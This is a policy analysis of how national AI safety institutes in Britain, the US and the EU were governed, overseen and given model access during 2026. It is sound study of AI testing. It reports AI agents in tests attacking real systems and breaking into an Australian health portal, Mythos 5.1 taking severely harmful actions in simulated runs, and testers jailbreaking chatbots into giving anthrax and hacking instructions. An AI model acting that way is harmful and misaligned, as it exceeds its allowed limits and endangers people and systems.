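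CAISI quickly took up the task of evaluating foreign models. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with the phrase "shortcomings and risks" in the headline. Senator Ted Budd cites the evaluation in *CAISI Letter* (2026). CAISI also kept testing American models, including ChatGPT Agent.

RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, treats both renamings as part of one movement from safety towards security. It is right that the vocabulary has changed and that national security now carries more weight. But Kyle removed a subject from his institute's work, while Lutnick gave his institute a stake in what its tests find. An institute with a brief to support American industry can still test a Chinese model competently, and its findings may well be correct. It will have a harder time persuading anyone in Beijing,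 or a neutral government choosing between suppliers, that it would have published a favourable result just as prominently.

### The Super Intelligence Force

In October 2026, President Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a Super Intelligence Force, a task force that coordinates federal work on AI. Clayton is a former Wall Street lawyer with no background in the technology industry, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). He has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and to recommend what role the federal government should play. If the 120 days began with the announcement on 4 October, the report is due at the beginning of February 2027.

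According to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*, the Force's charter calls for a review of AI risks and of how the government learns about breaches, hacks and other incidents, and for better responses under existing authorities. The other leaders Trump named come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. None comes from the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. The group reports to the president and his chief of staff.

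None of this clearly takes testing away from CAISI. The Force has to write a review, and Cybernews doesn't list testing models among the Force's tasks. Clayton's recommendations could still change CAISI's role, and the Force has already acted in a related area. On 9 October it announced that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026).

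A White House executive order of 29 September directs agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in reports, websites and other documents not governed by statute, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). The order does not change any tests, but it makes technical agencies describe their subject using the president's preferred term, which implies a level of capability that their scientists may not think any model has reached.

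### A committee asks for a meeting

In July 2026 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet AISI, but by September they had not met. The committee was finishing an inquiry into AI, business and the future of the workforce, and AISI was an obvious witness because of its work with the new jobs unit.

Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, then wrote to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete. His letter of 7 September, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026), complains that AISI had not confirmed the request until that week, and had then proposed a date in the party conference recess, when members would be away. Byrne wrote that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". He asked for a date when Parliament was sitting and a reply by 15 September.

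AISI had some excuse. The government had abolished its department in July, and the institute was also dealing with the test agents that had reached real systems late that month. But a change of department and a serious accident are both good reasons for a legislature to question an institute soon. AISI published a fairly candid account of the accident, but that doesn't replace questions from people the institute didn't choose.

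The reorganisation had also made it less clear whom AISI answers to. Byrne's committee scrutinises the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, but AISI had moved to the Prime Minister's office. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, holds posts in both, and Byrne sent him a copy of the letter. According to Beyond the Vote (2026), Byrne had already asked the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, on 22 July for up-to-date information on the department's remit and budget. A committee can seek evidence from a body outside its own department, but that body has less reason to treat the request as urgent.

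Members of Parliament get quicker answers from ministers. In March 2026 Baroness Lloyd took 15 days to answer a Lords question about AISI's capacity and partnerships (*Artificial Intelligence: Safety*, 2026). Narayan took nine days to answer one about how AISI learns of incidents in critical infrastructure (*Artificial Intelligence: National Security*, 2026). Written answers give the government's position, but they don't let members ask a scientist why a test missed something.

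In May 2026 the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out in the Commons that AISI's analysis of models before release had not stopped Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. She asked whether the voluntary approach needed review, according to Westminster Brief. That question was stronger than her point about AISI, which has a team that works on criminal misuse but can't block a product. If AISI takes the blame for harms that only a regulator or a new law could have prevented, ministers avoid a question they should answer.

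### What auditors, courts and Congress can check

The National Audit Office audits DSIT's accounts on Parliament's behalf. *DSIT annual report and accounts 2024-25* records that the Office gave that year's accounts a clean opinion, meaning that the figures give a true and fair view of the department's finances. The opinion gives Parliament no assurance about the quality of AISI's tests.

DSIT's performance measures don't fill that gap. The department's only indicator for the objective "technology you can trust", which covers AISI, was the share of adults who report potentially harmful content or behaviour online. That figure would not show whether AISI was succeeding or failing. The annual report instead lists AISI's outputs, such as testing more than 30 models and publishing its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. None of the ten principal risks on the department's register at the end of the year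 concerned harm from advanced AI. MPs can learn from the accounts what the government planned to spend on AISI, but very little about what that spending achieved.

A better measure would be hard to design, because counting the weaknesses found rewards an institute for testing bad models, while the number fixed depends on the developers. AISI could still report how often companies gave it enough time, how many of its findings led to a fix, and how often it later turned out to have missed something, all without publishing dangerous details.

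Courts play a smaller part because they mostly review decisions with legal consequences, and an institute that tests and advises makes few of those. A company that dislikes an AISI result has no fine or lost licence to appeal. In the EU, however, a company that the Commission fines under the AI Act can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice. The AI Office thus faces a stronger check than the weaker institutes, which have little power to abuse.

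In the United States, Congress controls spending and can write CAISI's tasks into law, while individual senators mostly send letters. In August 2026, Mark Warner and four other Democrats questioned the administration about oversight that his office called chaotic and opaque (*Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). They objected that companies couldn't tell what standard the government used to judge a model a national security risk. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) asks for a reply within 30 days and urges the administration to work with Congress on a framework that is "public, durable, and technically grounded".

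Such a letter has little force when its signatories belong to the minority party, which can't normally issue a subpoena by itself. CAISI's supporters also have difficulty deciding whom to address. Budd, a Republican, sent copies of his June letter to the secretaries of the Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security, the White House chief of staff and the director of the National Security Agency. With so many offices interested in AI testing, a senator may struggle to find the one responsible for a particular decision.

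### What stays confidential

The New York Times watched four AISI experts try to get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. The chatbot refused at first. The team then used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The newspaper agreed not to name the chatbot, for safety reasons.

Withholding the recipe is clearly justified, and withholding the chatbot's name is reasonable until the developer fixes the fault, because naming it would tell would-be poisoners which product to try. After the fix, that reason is weaker. Without the name, customers can't tell whether their employer uses the chatbot, and a competitor that spent more on safeguards gets no credit. The same article does name OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, which AISI's testers persuaded to give hacking tips after about six hours. AISI therefore seems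 to decide case by case what to disclose, and outsiders can't see how it decides.

The New York Times also reports that AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. According to a columnist in Mint, strict non-disclosure agreements bind AISI's staff, who are privately worried about the safety of new systems, and many of them would like more government intervention. The columnist names none of them, so this is weak evidence about what AISI's scientists think. But it illustrates how an agreement that protects a company's secrets can also keep a public servant's professional opinion from the public.

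Companies don't tell AISI's researchers how they train and build their leading models. An institute without this information can report what a model did in a test, but often can't explain why, or say whether the developer took a risk in training that the test didn't reveal.

Some of this secrecy protects the public and some protects trade secrets. A more suspect motive is AISI's interest in staying on good terms with the companies it tests. Their cooperation is voluntary, and a developer embarrassed by one result might be slower to offer its next model. There is no public evidence that AISI has softened or buried a finding for this reason, but if it had, the public would be unlikely to find out. Britain's Freedom of Information Act gives limited help because it has exemptions for national security and commercial interests, and AISI's most interesting documents could easily involve both.

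A practice from software security would help. Researchers who find a flaw commonly give the company time to fix it before they publish. AISI could do the same with failed safeguards, and name the product after a fixed delay unless it could give a reason not to. The senators' letter contains another workable idea, which is to ask for an unclassified reply with a classified annex if necessary, so that secrecy about some details doesn't become a reason to withhold the whole answer.

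### Inside the government or independent of it

People who want the institutes to stay inside government usually cite access to secret information first. AISI's former interim director, Adam Beaumont, came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and the institute works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre. Such links let weapons experts check a model's answers, as in CAISI's classified tests.

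This argument supports security clearances more strongly than it supports ministerial control. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, a public corporation with its own statute, handles sensitive information about nuclear sites. An independent AI institute could work with the intelligence agencies under similar rules, although the agencies might share less with people who aren't involved in the government's daily work.

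Speed is another attraction of keeping an institute inside a government department. AISI, which describes itself as "a startup in the government", published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model. A new statutory body might have taken longer. But AISI was fast because it had capable staff, working tests and early access, and none of these strictly requires it to be part of a department. Belonging to a department also exposes it to upheavals such as the one in July 2026.

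Trust is harder to assess. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview for testing, which suggests that Anthropic trusted it with a model the company was withholding from the public. State backing probably helped, but it does not guarantee access. In the autumn of 2026, the White House asked American companies to hold back new models from AISI for a time.

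The argument for independence rests mainly on the renamings. If one minister can end an institute's work on bias with a speech, another could end its work on loss of control. The counterargument is that elected politicians should choose a public body's priorities, and that unelected scientists have no special authority to decide what counts as discrimination. Kyle made this point when he told his audience in Munich that the institute's staff were not politicians, "nor should they be".

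This is a persuasive defence of letting ministers choose what AISI studies, which is all that Kyle's change affected. It doesn't extend to letting them choose what AISI concludes. The practical danger is that a minister who can end projects could stop research he or she dislikes before it produces a finding. A public mandate in law would at least force the minister to ask Parliament first.

Making an institute independent of ministers would do much less to reduce its closeness to industry. AISI recruits from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and an independent institute would have to hire from the same small pool. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic. He sold his stake after joining to avoid a conflict of interest, and probably gave up a large gain, because the company was then worth a tiny fraction of the $900 billion that the New York Times thought it might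 soon reach.

Selling shares deals with a tester's past interests, but a future employer can also influence them. Many of AISI's staff turned down pay packages worth millions to work there, and some call the job a "tour of duty", which implies that they expect to leave. Parliament has begun to notice the general problem. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, questioned the government about Matt Clifford, who had taken a senior role at Anthropic while chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Clifford resigned from ARIA, and Byrne asked whether the government would review its rules on moves between senior public posts and technology companies. Stricter rules would make it harder for AISI in particular to recruit, because scientists who had to wait a year before returning to industry would have one more reason not to join the government.

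Some proposals would bring the institute even closer to business. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help build a British industry of private firms that check AI systems, by supporting the firms' development and helping to set the requirements for government contracts. They recognise that this would take a deliberate political decision to widen AISI's mandate. AISI might also end up promoting the firms whose work it was supposed to judge.

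The worries about political redirection and closeness to industry therefore call for different remedies. An act of Parliament could list AISI's tasks and require it to publish results after a delay, while leaving it inside government with its access to secrets. That would make political redirection slower and more visible. Closeness to industry calls for rules about shareholdings, job offers and who may test a former employer's model, and AISI could adopt many of these without legislation.

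## Who decides which models the institutes may test

Even an institute independent of ministers and industry would need access to models. It can download an open-weight model like anyone else, but a closed model stays on the developer's computers, so the institute needs the developer's permission to test it. During 2026 the British institute found that it might also need the US government's permission.

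### What an access agreement gives an institute

In an access agreement, a developer voluntarily agrees to let an institute test its models. The US institute announced its first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. MeriTalk reports that CAISI has since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026, CAISI signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

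According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, these agreements let CAISI evaluate models before release and keep studying them afterward. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. Experts from other parts of the government can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Some of the models CAISI had examined by May were still unreleased, so American officials may know what a model can do long before other governments know it exists.

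The versions without safeguards are probably the most valuable thing the institutes get, because anyone can test the public version once it is on sale. When AISI examined OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, the company gave it versions of the model that don't refuse requests, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. OpenAI also shared inside information about the system that monitors the model, the summary says. A tester who can see why an attempt to get past a filter failed can design a better one much faster than an outsider who sees only that it failed.

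An agreement leaves the developer with considerable control. NIST's announcement mentions no minimum time for testing and no penalty for withholding a model. A company could submit three models for testing and withhold a fourth without breaking any term that NIST describes.

Developers also keep details of how they build their models from Parliament. In October 2026 METR, an American non-profit that measures AI capabilities, reported on how far AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. A House of Commons committee asked for the full text, and Anthropic refused because the redacted parts could help its competitors. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) then asked for a confidential copy. If Anthropic can refuse a parliamentary committee, AISI cannot insist on seeing such information either.

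Some British arrangements cover work other than testing, such as the AI Security Institute's separate memorandum with Google DeepMind on joint research. In the summer of 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Paul Sandle of Reuters that AISI had early access to almost every frontier model. This is hard to check because the government doesn't give a running commentary on such tests, as Narayan told a member of Parliament in January 2026. The MP had asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had all given AISI their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. A developer can therefore stop cooperating without the public noticing.

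Companies have several reasons to sign testing agreements. The institutes find faults for free. OpenAI, for example, fixed the weaknesses that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day. Government testers also know things about weapons that companies cannot legally find out for themselves. A developer that already submits its models can argue that compulsory testing would add little. CAISI announced its May agreements a day after reports that the White House was considering pre-clearance of new models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The companies must have started negotiating before then, but they would have known which way policy was moving.

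Another purpose NIST lists, helping the government understand "the state of international AI competition", has little to do with safety. A government that tests models partly to learn how it compares with other countries has reason to be careful about which other countries test the same models.

### Export controls on a language model

On 12 June 2026 the US government applied export controls to Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Export controls had previously restricted goods such as advanced chips, but these applied to an online service and required Anthropic to exclude foreign nationals, even those living in the United States. Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* reports that Anthropic suspended access more widely because it couldn't immediately tell which of its users were American.

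The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5, the version for general use, became available again worldwide. Access to Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions and is meant for defensive cybersecurity, resumed only for approved organisations.

Britain sought an exemption while the controls were in force. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that Downing Street lobbied Washington for several days, and that an unnamed source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of special treatment. Officials indicated that any relaxation would probably apply to everyone. Fable 5 later returned for everyone, which makes the source more believable on this point.

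AISI's earlier access to the models didn't help British users. British companies lost the use of Mythos and Fable on 12 June. Four days later, with the controls in force, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to both models before their release, according to the record of the debate. Britain had helped to check the models for risks, but an access agreement covers only testing and doesn't guarantee that a country's companies can keep using the models.

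Other European governments had less warning and less influence. On 17 June, two Dutch members of parliament asked their government about the shut-off. Aerdts (2026) replied in *Antwoord op vragen van de leden Oualhadj en El Boujdaini* on 31 August, two months after the controls had ended.

The White House then began to use requests as well as legal orders. In late June two of its offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. A source described the request to Axios as a security measure, and Axios called it the first such request before a launch (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). OpenAI agreed, according to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. Her source said both the company and the administration considered the model roughly equal to Mythos.

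It is unclear how voluntary such a request can be. Earlier that month President Trump had signed an executive order promising a "voluntary process" through which developers would share models with the government 30 days before a wider release. The order stated that this would not become a licensing regime. But *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reports that OpenAI's executives said in late June that the process did not yet exist. The company was deciding whether to accept an informal request two weeks after the government had used a formal order on its main competitor, and few companies would have refused in that position.

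By August the administration was finishing plans for a pre-release security review of closed models only, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026). CNBC later reported that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for their lists of partners who get restricted models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* recounts that the White House said participation was voluntary, but CNBC's two unnamed sources disagreed.

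### The model AISI didn't get

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to AISI. The Financial Times, which broke the story, reported that comparable American organisations had received the model and that no developer had previously kept a major model from AISI before launch. Unnamed British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist, the newspaper said. This account comes from The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, and The Next Web had not verified the Financial Times report.

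AISI confirmed the main point later that month in a letter to a parliamentary committee. It wrote that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model", according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. Mint reports that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, also said in the correspondence that AISI still had early access to other leading models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

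Anthropic gave no public reason at the time, but at least two explanations are plausible. One is that the American government wanted the model kept in the US. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that it was coordinating with the government to extend access to international partners, which suggests that the government had some say. The other is the accident of late July, when agents running Mythos 5 in an AISI test attacked real systems. Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. That would explain why Anthropic was nervous about AISI, but not why every organisation outside the US had to wait.

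eWeek also points to a puzzle. Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 to selected American organisations as well, and AISI was still able to test it in July. A restriction on customers had not previously been a restriction on AISI. Something changed between July and September, and neither Anthropic nor the American government has explained what.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. According to CNA, Politico cited two unnamed sources, a senior administration official and another person familiar with the matter. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which had also been involved in the GPT-5.6 request. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) notes that a British official, also unnamed, confirmed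 the report to Bloomberg the next day. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again share models with AISI before release. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic didn't immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. The request may be older than the first report, and AISI had not had access to Mythos 5.1 since the model's launch on 1 September.

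Narayan made the first on-the-record statement the day after the Telegraph's story. In a speech in London, he said that ministers had worked for several weeks with the US government and the developers "to retain access" for AISI to the most powerful models before release. He credited talks at the United Nations and a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. He also announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Google had planned to limit that model to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences 'likely, if not inevitable', minister warns*.

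Saying "retain" avoids admitting that AISI had lost anything. The Indian Express notes that ministers had never confirmed a general loss of access. Everyone who described the request did so anonymously, and Washington never publicly stated the terms of the request or of its withdrawal. The public record therefore does not show whether American testers still go first. Everything Narayan said would be consistent with AISI receiving each model the day after CAISI had finished with it.

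Model by model, AISI's access in 2026 was better than the headlines suggested:

| Model and month of release | Did AISI test it? | Who confirmed it by name or in an official document |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Yes | AISI and Narayan |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June | Yes, before release | A minister in the House of Lords |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Not before release | AISI's letter to the committee |
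| GPT-6 Astra, September | Yes, before release | De Zoete |
| Gemini 4 Argon, autumn | Tests under way by 12 October | Narayan |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | Yes, before release | AISI |

The public evidence doesn't establish that AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. Narayan named only Gemini 4 Argon, and "the latest generation" may or may not include the Anthropic model. He may have been following the government's usual practice of not disclosing which models AISI tests, although he did name Google's.

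The gap matters because of what AISI had found in the previous version. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of its simulated runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5, but cautioned that the test doesn't predict real-world behaviour. That would be a large improvement in the kind of behaviour that caused the July accident. AISI would have been well placed to check the figure because it is independent and had already seen the problem.

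### Who should go first

The unnamed American official gave Politico two reasons for the request. The United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before sharing the models with partners, and it wanted to go first "because they're American companies".

The security argument has some force. A model that finds weaknesses in software helps whoever has it first repair their own systems or break into someone else's. Each additional organisation that holds a version without safeguards also makes it more likely to leak or escape. American officials could have cited AISI's own accident, though in the press reports they didn't. On these grounds, it would be reasonable to give a head start of a few weeks to the country whose systems are the most likely targets.

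The other reason is a claim of ownership, and it would apply equally to a harmless model. The official added that it had been the policy for the United States to test every new frontier model first. This may be true, since CAISI could have finished its tests of GPT-6 Astra before AISI started. But if Britain had always gone second without complaint, it is unclear why the White House needed to make a new request, or why British officials treated it as a change.

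The British government replied publicly that the risks "do not stop at national borders" and that no country can deal with them alone. A spokesperson said this about Mythos 5.1 in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* and used the same sentence two weeks later about the White House request. An incident in Australia, in which an American system harmed an ally, supported the British position. The day before Politico's story, Australian officials disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June and gained access to files, though the Australian government knew of no personal medical records that the agent had seen.

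This reply shows only that Britain needs to know what the tests find, not that it must run them itself. If CAISI tested every model thoroughly and shared the results, AISI could spend its time on other things. The British case therefore depends on whether anyone could rely on CAISI to do this, and the evidence from 2026 isn't encouraging. N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*, an Associated Press report in Spanish, describes a centre that has lost staff, has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. The administration has also renamed the centre again, adding "superintelligence" to the title. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices, which critics fear could lead to pressure on the centre's findings.

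When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. If he is right, American users also lose when AISI can't test a model, because they would be relying on the team with less capacity.

The order of testing matters most when time is short. AISI had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra. If a developer allows two weeks for all outside testing and American officials use the first twelve days, a foreign institute can describe the model but has almost no chance to influence it. Letting both institutes start together, with AISI working under agreed security conditions, would protect American systems nearly as well. The United States would lose only its head start in finding weaknesses, which may be what Washington most wanted to keep.

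### Two vetoes

Either the developer or the American government can prevent any institute outside the United States from testing an unreleased American model. The developer can decline because the agreement is voluntary. The government can stop a willing developer with export controls, as in June, or with a request, as in September.

The case of Mythos 5.1 shows how hard it is for an outsider to tell whether a company or its government is behind a decision to withhold a model. Anthropic withheld the model more than three weeks before anyone reported a request from the White House. The company may have been obeying an earlier request, anticipating one, or acting for its own reasons. AISI's position was the same in each case, but the remedy would differ. Britain could offer a reluctant company better security or a narrower test, but it can do little except lobby if the US government is reluctant.

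Lobbying failed in June and apparently succeeded in October, although British ministers have an interest in claiming the credit and the administration may have had its own reasons for changing course. The result does not seem secure. NDTV Profit reports that when Bloomberg asked Narayan how long the arrangement would last, he answered that a country which depends on "someone else's technology" has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He added that he was very confident AISI would be able to test the latest generation, but he was speaking only about the models that existed then.

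Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, drew a harsher conclusion from the Mythos 5.1 case. He thinks any British strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. On this view, a British-led group of institutes that depends on early access to American models could look to Americans like an attempt to govern their technology from abroad. Trump's remarks in September are consistent with this view. When the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a single set of global principles and standards for AI, Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard.

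McBride's forecast already looks too confident in one respect, since AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch two months later. But he was right that Washington could cut off access, and nothing in the October reversal prevents it from doing so again. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, had observed in July that it was unclear whether Britain would have access to the most advanced AI and on what terms, and over the following months the terms became somewhat clearer but not much more reassuring.

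The institutes in Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada and Australia are in a weaker position than AISI, as Kenya's would be if the government created it. None of them received Mythos Preview in April, when AISI was the only government body outside the United States to have it. The June controls also covered their nationals. None had Mythos 5.1 at its launch, if Anthropic's statement to AISI was accurate. These facts concern only one developer's most restricted models, so they don't rule out that one of the six has tested another company's model before release. But they show that American allies and founding members of the Network have no automatic right to a model.

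Neither veto applies to open-weight models or the public versions of closed ones, which any of these institutes can test. But they need permission to test a closed model before its release or without its safeguards.

### What the law adds in the EU

The EU has tried to remove the developer's veto through legislation. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model when the provider's documents don't show whether the provider complies with the law, or when it needs to investigate a serious risk at European level. It can demand access to the model, including the source code, through the provider's ordinary technical interface or by other means, and it can appoint independent experts to test the model.

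A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a provider to reduce a risk, and to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

These powers mostly begin when a model reaches the market. The Act exempts research, testing and development before that point. Lawyers could argue about the limits of this exemption, because the Act also expects providers of the riskiest models to manage risks during development. The code of practice asks its signatories to prepare a safety report for the AI Office before they put such a model on the market. The Office may therefore receive the developer's report early, but the Act gives it no general right to a period for testing the model before launch.

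The Act also applies only to models that providers place on the EU market, wherever those providers are based. This gives the Commission strong leverage over products that European customers can buy, but little over Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations. The Commission can't fine a company for keeping a model away from Europe. A very demanding law might even encourage companies to release their most dangerous models elsewhere first, although the size of the European market limits how long they would want to wait.

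The EU has so far made slower progress with Anthropic than Britain has. In April, while AISI was publishing its results on Mythos Preview, Politico asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about their contact with Anthropic. Only Germany's confirmed that it was in talks, and it had not been able to test the model. The AI Office was in contact with Anthropic under the code of practice but would not tell Politico whether it had access, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*.

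Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in late May. The two sides then argued for months about what kind of access to give, and the American restrictions complicated the talks. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 but would not get Mythos 5.1. The Commission's new powers had begun 39 days before this confirmation and may have strengthened its position. But the case is better evidence of what patient negotiation can achieve than of what the law can, because a spokesperson credited "constructive engagement" and ENISA is not the body that enforces the Act.

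Britain had early access to models even though no law required it, while the EU had a law but no early access. The law is still useful because the two arrangements protect against different things. If OpenAI fell out with the British government, AISI could immediately lose access to the company's next model. If OpenAI fell out with the Commission, the Office could still demand to examine any general-purpose model that the company sold in Europe.

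Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wants governments to make independent testing compulsory, since an institute that relies on companies to volunteer "has no teeth". Britain could pass such a law. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to legislate "wherever necessary" but did not commit to compulsory testing. Ministers already have powers over chatbots that produce illegal content, as one told the Commons in May, according to Westminster Brief. A British law could go further than the EU's by requiring a test before a model goes on sale. This would give AISI a firm right to test models that companies want to sell in Britain.

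Such a law would remove the developer's veto over those models but not the US government's. If the US government forbade a company to share a model with AISI, the company would almost certainly stay out of the British market rather than break either country's law. A law based on sales also wouldn't cover a model that its developer is still testing. The OpenAI agent that entered the Australian health portal was reportedly part of a test, and it could have entered whether or not it was on sale in Australia.

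## What the Network's members do together

The Network's members have worked mainly on testing methods. Since November 2024 they have published three joint tests, a list of points they agree on, and a guidance document. Membership doesn't give an institute access to unreleased models.

### How the Network runs

Britain's main job as coordinator in 2026 was to turn the members' discussions into detailed guidance, according to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The coordinator doesn't host every meeting. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting where Britain took over, and the members planned to meet again at the India AI Impact Summit in early 2026, although India is not a member.

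Shortly before the Network launched, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) noted in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that it had no formal procedures for admitting members or making decisions. They thought the Network was better seen as a gathering of separate bodies than as a body in its own right. *Safer together*, an article from the same period, recommended a secretariat to handle admissions, draft terms of reference and secure funding.

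The Network's founding mission statement and its announcements of December 2025, February 2026 and July 2026 mention no secretariat, common budget, voting rule or admission procedure. The announcements also don't explain how the members chose Britain as coordinator or what powers the coordinator has. The members may have arrangements they haven't announced.

The members seem to cover their own costs. In the joint tests, each institute contributed its own staff, and the lead institutes ran the models on their own systems. The members also seem to adopt texts by consensus. When people at the San Diego meeting couldn't agree on how flexible a standard report template should be, the Network published the matter as an "open question". This is a sensible way for ten quite different bodies to publish something without a vote, but it probably means that one reluctant member can keep a point off the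 agreed list.

### Three joint tests

| Test | Members with a published role | Models tested | Languages | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom and Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | 14 in one part | Three benchmarks |
| Languages and cybersecurity, February 2025 | All ten, with a minor role for the United States | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | 10 | More than 6,000 translated prompts, 130,000 cyber prompts and 40 cyber tasks for agents |
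| Agents, July 2025 | All except the United States | Four unnamed models | 9 in the fraud and data-leak part | 156 tasks per language and 119 cyber tasks |

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its first exercise as a "proof-of-concept". The three lead institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, on standard sets of questions called benchmarks. According to a Korean-language summary by Korea AISI, these were GSM8K (school mathematics), SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) and MMMLU (general knowledge in many languages). The model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. Multilingual testing was feasible, according to the Korean summary, but the institutes needed to align their methods.

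**Ten languages.** The next exercise tested whether a model's safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes took existing English prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, and translated them into nine languages, including French and Telugu. Singapore's institute ran them on two open-weight models using Moonshot, its own testing software. Another language model and people at the institutes both judged whether each answer was acceptable, and the human judgement counted where the two disagreed.

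On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, but results in every language were within about 10 to 15% of the English result. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreak prompts. On privacy, both models unexpectedly did worse in English than in some other languages.

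The automated judge was less reliable than these averages might suggest. It disagreed with human evaluators on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones, usually because the model began with a warning and then helped anyway. In one case, a user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model mentioned legal and ethical considerations but also explained what such a test requires. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, while the human evaluator rejected it.

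A subtler problem was that even a correctly translated prompt might not be an equivalent test in a country with different laws. Canada's institute, which handled Cantonese, found that a prompt about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested respect for copyright, because the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

Vij and colleagues name both models but don't say which one got which score. The purpose was to improve methods, not to rank products, but for a company choosing between Mistral Large and Gemma 2, the most useful finding would be which of them gave unacceptable answers about a quarter of the time.

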